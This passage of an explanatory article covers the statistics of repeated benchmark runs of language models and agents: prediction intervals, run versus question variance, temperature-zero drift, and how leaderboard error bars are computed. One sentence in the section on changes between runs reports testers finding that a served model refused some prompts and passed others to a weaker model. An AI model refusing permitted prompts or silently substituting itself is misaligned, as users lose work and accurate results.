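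With ten runs that average 80% and have a standard deviation of 2.2 points, the interval that contains 95% of later runs, with 95% confidence, is 72.6% to 87.4%. With 100 runs it narrows to 75.1% to 84.9%, compared with a prediction interval of 75.6% to 84.4%. Both intervals approach 80% ± 4.3 points as the number of runs grows. Even if the limits were known exactly, about one run in 20 would fall outside them, so a nightly benchmark would set off a false alarm about every three weeks. An engineer who wants fewer alarms can choose an interval that covers a larger share of runs, such as 99%.

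### Lopsided scores and changing models

The normal approximation works poorly for models with near-perfect scores. Suppose a model always gets 97 of 100 questions right and gets each of the other three right half the time. Its scores average 98.5% with a standard deviation of 0.9 points, and ten typical runs give a prediction interval of about 96.4% to 100.6%, even though the only possible scores are 97%, 98%, 99% and 100%. A simulation based on the individual questions never produces a score above 100% and also reproduces any skew in the scores.

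An evaluator who has only the total scores can use the lowest and highest as the limits of a prediction interval. If all the runs come from the same distribution, the next score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of $n+1$ scores, so it lies between the earlier minimum and maximum with probability $(n-1)/(n+1)$, or slightly more when scores can tie. For the 23 runs of LiveMCPBench, the interval from 57.9% to 76.8% has about 92% coverage. The method requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it takes 39 runs to reach 95% coverage.

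All these forecasts assume that the next run comes from the same process as the earlier ones. Contini, Spence and Stanley (2024), in *Introducing prediction intervals for sample means*, stress this condition and note that a result outside the interval may mean that the population has changed. For a model on a company's server, the change could be a software or hardware update. Blackwell and colleagues ran nominally the same version of GPT-3.5 Turbo 90 times through Microsoft's service and 90 times through OpenAI's. The average scores were 83.3% and 84.0% respectively, a difference larger than chance would easily explain. Zhou and colleagues also warn that stored responses or changes in the serving system would violate their assumption of independent runs.

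Runs collected in a single afternoon can miss this variation. Suppose the invented model's fixed-benchmark accuracy also shifted from day to day with a standard deviation of 2 points. A 95% prediction interval from ten runs on one day would contain the score of a run on another day only about 81% of the time. Spreading the ten runs over ten days would include the daily shifts in $s$, and the ordinary formula would again be appropriate. If the model is changing steadily in one direction, though, old runs will predict new scores poorly however the evaluator schedules them.

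### Checking a forecast against new runs

An evaluator can check a prediction interval against the next score, whereas the true accuracy that a confidence interval estimates is usually never known. The evaluator should record the interval before the new run, so that nobody can adjust it afterwards. Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, kept timestamped records of two predictions about how consistently repeated sampling would label the same training questions as difficult. The later measurements matched both predictions.

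One new score is weak evidence either way. A correct 95% interval misses one score in 20, and an interval with only 80% coverage still contains four in five. Comparing many new runs with a single interval doesn't solve the problem, because all the comparisons share the same error in the estimated average and spread. A fairer test repeats the whole procedure:

1. Choose many combinations of models and benchmarks, and run each combination 11 times.
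2. Compute a 95% prediction interval from the first ten runs of each.
3. Count how many of the intervals contain the 11th score.

With 100 independent combinations and correct intervals, the count should usually lie between 90 and 99. A count of 80 would show that the intervals are too narrow, or that the models changed between the 10th and 11th runs. The evaluator should also note whether the misses are mostly above or below the intervals. If nearly all are below, the scores may be skewed or the models may be getting worse.

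Width matters as well as coverage, since an interval from 0% to 100% would never miss. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) reports both for a different kind of forecast, in which software predicts a model's score on a benchmark it hasn't taken. In one test, the software received more and more of a benchmark's scores while the same ten stayed hidden. The 80% intervals continued to contain about 80% of the hidden scores, while their median width fell from 32.3 to 23.0 points. An evaluator forecasting reruns can compare the formula based on total scores with the question-level model in the same way, and choose the one with narrower intervals if both have the right coverage.

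## What repeated runs of language models show

The forecast for a rerun depends on how much of a score's variance comes from chance in the model's answers and how much comes from the choice of questions. Zhou and colleagues measured these shares in spring 2026.

### Sixteen models on 99 coding problems

The 16 models came from five providers. Each model answered every problem five times with a detailed prompt and five times with a minimal one, in most cases at a temperature of 0.3. The practice site's software marked the programs, and the researchers counted a program as correct only if the software fully accepted it. They had planned to use 100 problems, but five requests to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for one problem got no response, so they dropped that problem for every model. This left 99 problems and 15,840 marked answers.

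With the detailed prompt, the average model had the same result, pass or fail, in all five runs on 79.7% of the problems. The share ranged from 64.6% to 94.9% across models. The invented benchmark is similar, because five runs would all give the same result on its 80 fixed questions and, by luck, on about one of the 20 uncertain ones.

Five runs of 99 problems produce 495 answers, and it is tempting to treat them as 495 independent questions. For GPT-4.1, which averaged 59.6%, the choice of method changes the width of the 95% interval by a factor of four:

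| Method | Target | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the problems fixed and count only run-to-run variation | Fixed-benchmark accuracy | 4.1 points |
| Pool all 495 answers | Neither accuracy | 8.6 points |
| Resample the problems, then the answers to each | Population accuracy | 18.2 points |

Zhou and colleagues excluded two models with inconsistent settings from their summary figures. For the other 14, the pooled interval was typically 2.05 times too narrow for population accuracy and 1.96 times too wide for fixed-benchmark accuracy. In simulations of three of the models, the interval contained population accuracy only 60% to 72% of the time, but it almost always contained fixed-benchmark accuracy.

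Predicting the score of the next run requires a fourth interval, the prediction interval. The run part of GPT-4.1's variance is 0.0545, so single runs have a standard deviation of 2.3 points and the 95% prediction interval for a sixth run is 10.1 points wide. The pooled interval is the closest of the three in width, but only because there happened to be five runs. With 20 runs, the pooled interval would be half as wide, while the prediction interval would shrink only to 9.4 points.

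Zhou and colleagues also asked how much repetition can do for an estimate of population accuracy. With $V_q$ for the question part of the variance and $V_r$ for the run part, endless runs reduce the variance of the score by a factor of

$$\frac{V_q + V_r}{V_q} = 1 + \frac{V_r}{V_q}.$$

This was 1.34 for the median model and ranged from 1.05 to 1.71 across all 14. An interval's width is proportional to the square root of the variance, so unlimited repeat runs would narrow the median model's interval by 14%, and no model's by more than 23%.

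Adding new problems helps more than collecting new answers to existing ones, but it also costs more. If a new problem costs $c_p$ and one answer costs $c_g$, the best number of runs for a given budget is $\sqrt{V_r c_p/(V_q c_g)}$. On this benchmark, repetition becomes worthwhile when a problem costs about 3.5 times as much as an answer, and five runs are best when it costs about 88 times as much.

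All five requests for a problem went out in the same batch job, so the data can't show whether scores drift from week to week. Because the site enforces time limits, identical code can also get different verdicts, which would make the models look less consistent than they are.

### How the mix of questions sets the share

Miller works through a benchmark that behaves very differently. Suppose the success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The run part is the average of $p(1-p)$, and the question part is the variance of $p$:

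$$V_r = \int_0^1 (p - p^2)\,dp = \frac{1}{2}-\frac{1}{3} = \frac{1}{6}, \qquad V_q = \frac{1}{3}-\frac{1}{4} = \frac{1}{12}.$$

Run noise now makes up two-thirds of the total variance. Averaging two runs cuts the variance of the score by a third, and averaging four cuts it by half. With more runs, the reduction approaches two-thirds.

Both results fit one formula. If the success probabilities follow a Beta($a$, $b$) distribution, the run part's share of the variance is

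$$\frac{a+b}{a+b+1}.$$

In a Beta($a$, $b$) distribution, a small $a+b$ pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1, where a model almost always repeats its result. Miller's even spread is Beta(1, 1). Wang reports that Beta($p$, $1-p$), where $p$ is the model's average accuracy, fits the question-level results of many benchmarks well. In that distribution $a+b$ is 1, so the two parts of the variance are equal.

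| Mix of questions | $a+b$ | Run part's share | Most that repetition can narrow the interval for population accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller's even spread | 2 | 67% | 42% |
| Wang's typical benchmark | 1 | 50% | 29% |
| Invented benchmark (closest fit) | 0.45 | 31% | 17% |
| Median model in Zhou and colleagues' data | 0.34 | 26% | 14% |

When the parts are equal, the usual single-run interval also contains 95% of reruns. On a benchmark that matches Wang's description, a reader who misuses the interval to forecast reruns would therefore be about right, but only by coincidence.

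### Comparing two models on the same questions

Wang's main finding, from December 2025, is that run noise is usually larger than question noise, which seems at first to conflict with Zhou and colleagues' results. Wang collected question-level results for more than 100,000 pairs of models. On MATH500, where each model answered each of 500 mathematics problems about 1,000 times, the questions typically contributed less than half as much standard error as the runs. For two versions of one model in training, tested on 500 software-repair tasks, the questions contributed about a sixth as much as the runs.

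These figures are for the *difference* between two models that answer the same questions. If $Y_A$ and $Y_B$ are the marks of models A and B on one question, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y_A - Y_B) = \mathrm{Var}(p_A - p_B) + \mathbb{E}[p_A(1-p_A)] + \mathbb{E}[p_B(1-p_B)].$$

A question that is equally hard for both models lowers both scores by the same amount, so its difficulty cancels out of the first term. The random variation in one model's answers is independent of the other's, so it doesn't cancel, and the two run-to-run variances add.

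Suppose a developer improves the invented model so that it always gets four of the 20 uncertain questions right, which raises its accuracy from 80% to 82%. The two versions' success probabilities differ by 0.5 on 4% of the questions and are equal on the rest, so the question part of the variance of the difference is $0.04 \times 0.5^2 - 0.02^2$, or 0.0096. The run part is 0.05 from the old version plus 0.04 from the new one. Run noise therefore makes up 90% of the variance of the difference, compared with 31% of the variance of the old model's score.

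Repetition is therefore much more useful for comparisons. With one run of each version, the difference has a standard error of 3.2 points, so the two-point improvement can't be distinguished from noise. The standard error falls to 1.2 points with 20 runs of each and would be 1.0 with unlimited runs. If the two versions had answered separate sets of questions, the standard error with a single run of each would have been 5.5 points. Wang makes a similar estimate for HumanEval, a set of 164 coding questions. For two models near 50% accuracy to be statistically distinguishable, their scores have to differ by 11 points with single runs and no pairing, by 8 points with pairing, and by 2 to 4 points with pairing and averaging over many runs.

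Pairing can't cancel differences in what the models are good at. Zhou and colleagues compared adjacent models in their ranking on the same problems, with five runs each, and still found no significant difference at the 95% level for 12 of the 15 pairs. Some of the gaps were tiny, such as the 0.6 points between GPT-4.1 and its smaller version. Temperature probably matters too. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang found that most of the noise came from the runs at a temperature of 0.8 and from the questions at 0.2, while the total noise was about the same. Wang's rule is for temperatures from 0.7 to 1, whereas Zhou and colleagues mostly used 0.3.

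### Thirty runs per setting

Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonBENCH*, ran every setting 30 times on six tasks. They compared 12 models and, separately, ten reasoning strategies, such as generating several answers and taking a vote, on one small model. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the best model beat its nearest competitor in 88% of head-to-head runs, and the best strategy did so in 77%. If the scores of these two strategies are normally distributed with equal spread, their averages are only about one run-to-run standard deviation apart. Someone who ran each of them once on the same questions would pick the worse one about a quarter of the time.

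They also split the variance of the individual marks and attributed only 0.6% of it to repeated runs in the comparison of models, and 1.2% in the comparison of strategies. A repeat effect in their analysis raises or lowers a whole run. Luck on a single answer goes into the unexplained remainder, which was about a quarter of the variance in both comparisons, so the small repeat effect doesn't show that scores barely change between runs. It does suggest that answers within a run are nearly independent, as the formula for run-to-run variation assumes.

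Potamitis and colleagues tried several ways to make the scores steadier. Clearer prompts and better answer extraction raised the averages but not the consistency, and more reasoning effort didn't reliably improve either. On a number puzzle where the strategies rate their own intermediate steps, replacing those ratings with correct ones reduced the spread of scores.

### Agents and their equipment

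Runs of the same model have more opportunities to diverge when it works as an agent. Bjarnason and colleagues ran 12 combinations of model, temperature and *scaffold* (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) ten times each on 500 software-repair tasks. Each combination's best and worst scores were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. They report standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.8 points, which is consistent with these gaps because ten normally distributed scores have an expected range of about three standard deviations. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), they calculated that detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine runs and detecting a one-point improvement takes about 36. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed because the standard error falls only with the square root of that number.

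Repeated runs of agents also give mixed results more often than repeated runs on the coding problems. *AgentLens* (2026), a test of coding agents, ran one model five times on 32 combinations of a scenario and a type of user. The model passed 15 every time, failed one every time and gave mixed results on the other 16. The researchers chose a mid-range model to expose variation, so half is probably more than usual. The table compares the share of tasks on which five attempts all have the same result. The rows for Bjarnason and colleagues come from their estimates of how often five attempts all succeed or all fail.

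| Test | Same result in all five attempts |
|---|---|
| Invented benchmark | 81% |
| Zhou and colleagues, average model | 80% |
| Bjarnason and colleagues, Devstral-2 | 73% |
| Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE-preview | 63% |
| *AgentLens*, GLM-5.1 | 50% |
| Miller's even spread | 33% |

*ORAgentBench* (2026) gives enough detail to estimate the run part directly. An agent attempted 107 planning and optimisation tasks three times each. It passed 47 at least once but only 14 every time, so 33 had mixed results. Zhou and colleagues' formula gives a run part of 0.10, about half of the total variance, and a standard deviation of 3.1 points between runs. The true variation between runs may be higher, since the researchers chose one of the three runs because it resembled their main result.

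The computers that agents work on also affect scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that the same Claude model scored 6 points higher on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 terminal tasks, with unlimited computing resources than under strict limits. Some of the gain came from fewer crashes, but the agent could also use approaches that needed more memory than the limits allowed. On 227 software-repair tasks, five times the memory added 1.54 points. Changing the scaffold can have a larger effect. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that it moved scores on SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair benchmark that Bjarnason and colleagues used, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

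These are differences in settings, not run-to-run variation as defined here. However, someone who tries to reproduce a published score may not know the original settings, in which case both settings and run-to-run variation affect the result. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the setups are documented and match.

### Runs that differ at temperature zero

Rounding and changes in batch size can make scores vary even at temperature 0. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that fixing the random seed doesn't prevent this, since the seed controls only the random draws.

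A tiny numerical change usually doesn't affect which token a model picks. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how much token probabilities shift between runs and found negligible shifts for probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant ones between 0.2 and 0.8. At temperature 0, a shift changes the chosen token only when the two most likely tokens are almost tied. Long answers contain many near-ties, and after the first different token, the model continues from a different text.

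Agents' scores can vary as much between runs at temperature 0 as they do with random sampling. Bjarnason and colleagues found standard deviations of 1.0 to 1.8 points at temperature 0, no lower than at the usual temperatures. One agent's standard deviation was 0.7 points at the usual temperature and 1.2 at temperature 0, although with only ten runs at each, the difference could be chance. Potatmitis and colleagues also found as much spread at temperature 0 as at 0.7. Zhou and colleagues expect run-to-run variation to approach zero as the temperature does, which is more plausible for a model writing one short program than for an agent that takes dozens of steps.

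Temperature 0 can also change what the benchmark measures. With the same scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0. In Miller's example, the probabilities of answering each question correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Rounding each probability to 0 or 1 removes the variance between runs but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4.

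*WatchPoint* (2026) compares two runs of a web-programming agent at temperature 0. Of 980 tasks, 113 (11.5%) changed between pass and fail. Half that share estimates the average run-to-run variance of a task's score, so if the tasks were independent, the overall score would have a run-to-run standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But the changes came in groups. In one project, seven tasks changed together, and its pass rate fell from 30% to 0%. The true standard deviation is therefore probably larger than 0.8 points, as with other clustered questions.

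Exact repeatability is possible, but *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) notes that software that gives the same results at every batch size processes fewer requests in a given time. It also describes a method that reduces throughput less by enforcing repeatability only for the requests that need it.

### Changes between one run and the next

Forecasts also fail when a company changes what it serves under the same name. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that independent testers of Claude Fable 5 found that it refused some prompts and passed others to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. On the ProgramBench benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%. If Anthropic changed the rules for passing on prompts, a rerun would test a different mixture of models.

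Anthropic's engineers noticed that benchmark pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because the servers respond more slowly when busy, but they haven't measured the effect. They suggest running a benchmark at several times of day and on several days.

Benchmarks also change. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* describes repairs to 28 of the 89 tasks, some of which had stopped working properly because outside software they relied on had changed. An unchanged agent could have lost points on those tasks from one month to the next. Terminal-Bench's version numbers now show how much users need to redo after an update. If the first number changes, they have to rerun everything. If the second changes, they only have to regrade the old answers, and if the third changes, the old results still stand.

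### What published error bars show

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard with a score of 87.4% ± 1.8. An earlier copy of Terminal-Bench's own leaderboard has margins in the same form, based on five attempts at each task. The margins appear without an explanation, but their probable meaning can be worked out.

With 89 tasks and five attempts, the standard error of 87.4% would be 1.6 points if all the variance were run noise, and more if some of it came from the questions. A 95% interval for population accuracy would therefore extend at least 3.1 points each way, so ± 1.8 is too small to be one. It is also too large to be a standard error for fixed-benchmark accuracy, which could not exceed 1.6. It is probably not the standard deviation of the five run scores either, because standard deviations from five scores typically vary by about a third, and the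 13 margins on the earlier leaderboard all lie between 2.0 and 2.9. The best explanation is a 95% confidence interval for fixed-benchmark accuracy, calculated from the results on individual tasks. This agrees with Wang, who says that Terminal-Bench's confidence intervals account only for run noise and calls that incorrect. Such an interval is suitable for average performance on these 89 tasks, but not for terminal skills in general.

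On that reading, the same results imply these other 95% margins:

| Target | Margin around 87.4% |
|---|---|
| Fixed-benchmark accuracy | ± 1.8 |
| Average of the next five runs | ± 2.5 |
| Score of the next single run | ± 4.4 |
| Population accuracy | ± 5.9 |

Anthropic's charts have a different label, which Arawjo (2026) quotes in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* as "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems". Arawjo objects that it doesn't specify whether the bars are standard errors or confidence intervals. Sampling within problems means redrawing the recorded answers to each problem while keeping the problems fixed, so the bars show how much run noise affects the estimate of fixed-benchmark accuracy. They are probably slightly too short even for that purpose. In Zhou and colleagues' simulations with five runs, nominal 95% intervals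 of this type contained fixed-benchmark accuracy 86% to 91% of the time. Widening them by 12% would correct for the small number of runs.

Vellum, a software company, reports Anthropic's results for Terminal-Bench-Science, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% and Claude Fable 5 scored 24.7%, with standard errors of 3.5 to 4.5 points. The 95% margins would be about twice as large, at 7 to 9 points. The 28-point gap is more than four times the standard error of the difference, so it is far too large to be chance. But readers can't tell whether the standard errors apply only to these tasks or also to similar scientific work unless they know whether question-sampling variation is included.

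Arawjo also found standard errors in charts from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, and a chart from the data company Scale AI with a margin labelled only "range". The one clearly labelled 95% confidence interval he came across was from the independent evaluator METR. He recommends that developers plot 95% intervals, because readers treat a bar of one standard error as almost certain to contain the true value when it has only about 68% coverage. This corrects the confidence level, but doubling a standard error that contains only run noise still gives a 95% interval for accuracy on the fixed benchmark, which can be far too narrow for population accuracy.

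A publisher can avoid the ambiguity by reporting both kinds of variation. *Let Execution Do the Teaching* (2026) does this for several versions of a coding model, each tested four times on 26 tasks. One version solved 11 or 12 tasks in every trial, and the 95% interval from resampling whole tasks runs from 7.5 to 15. Another solved between 5 and 9, with an interval from 3.25 to 9.5. The intervals are similar in width, but the first version's score in a fifth trial would be much easier to predict.
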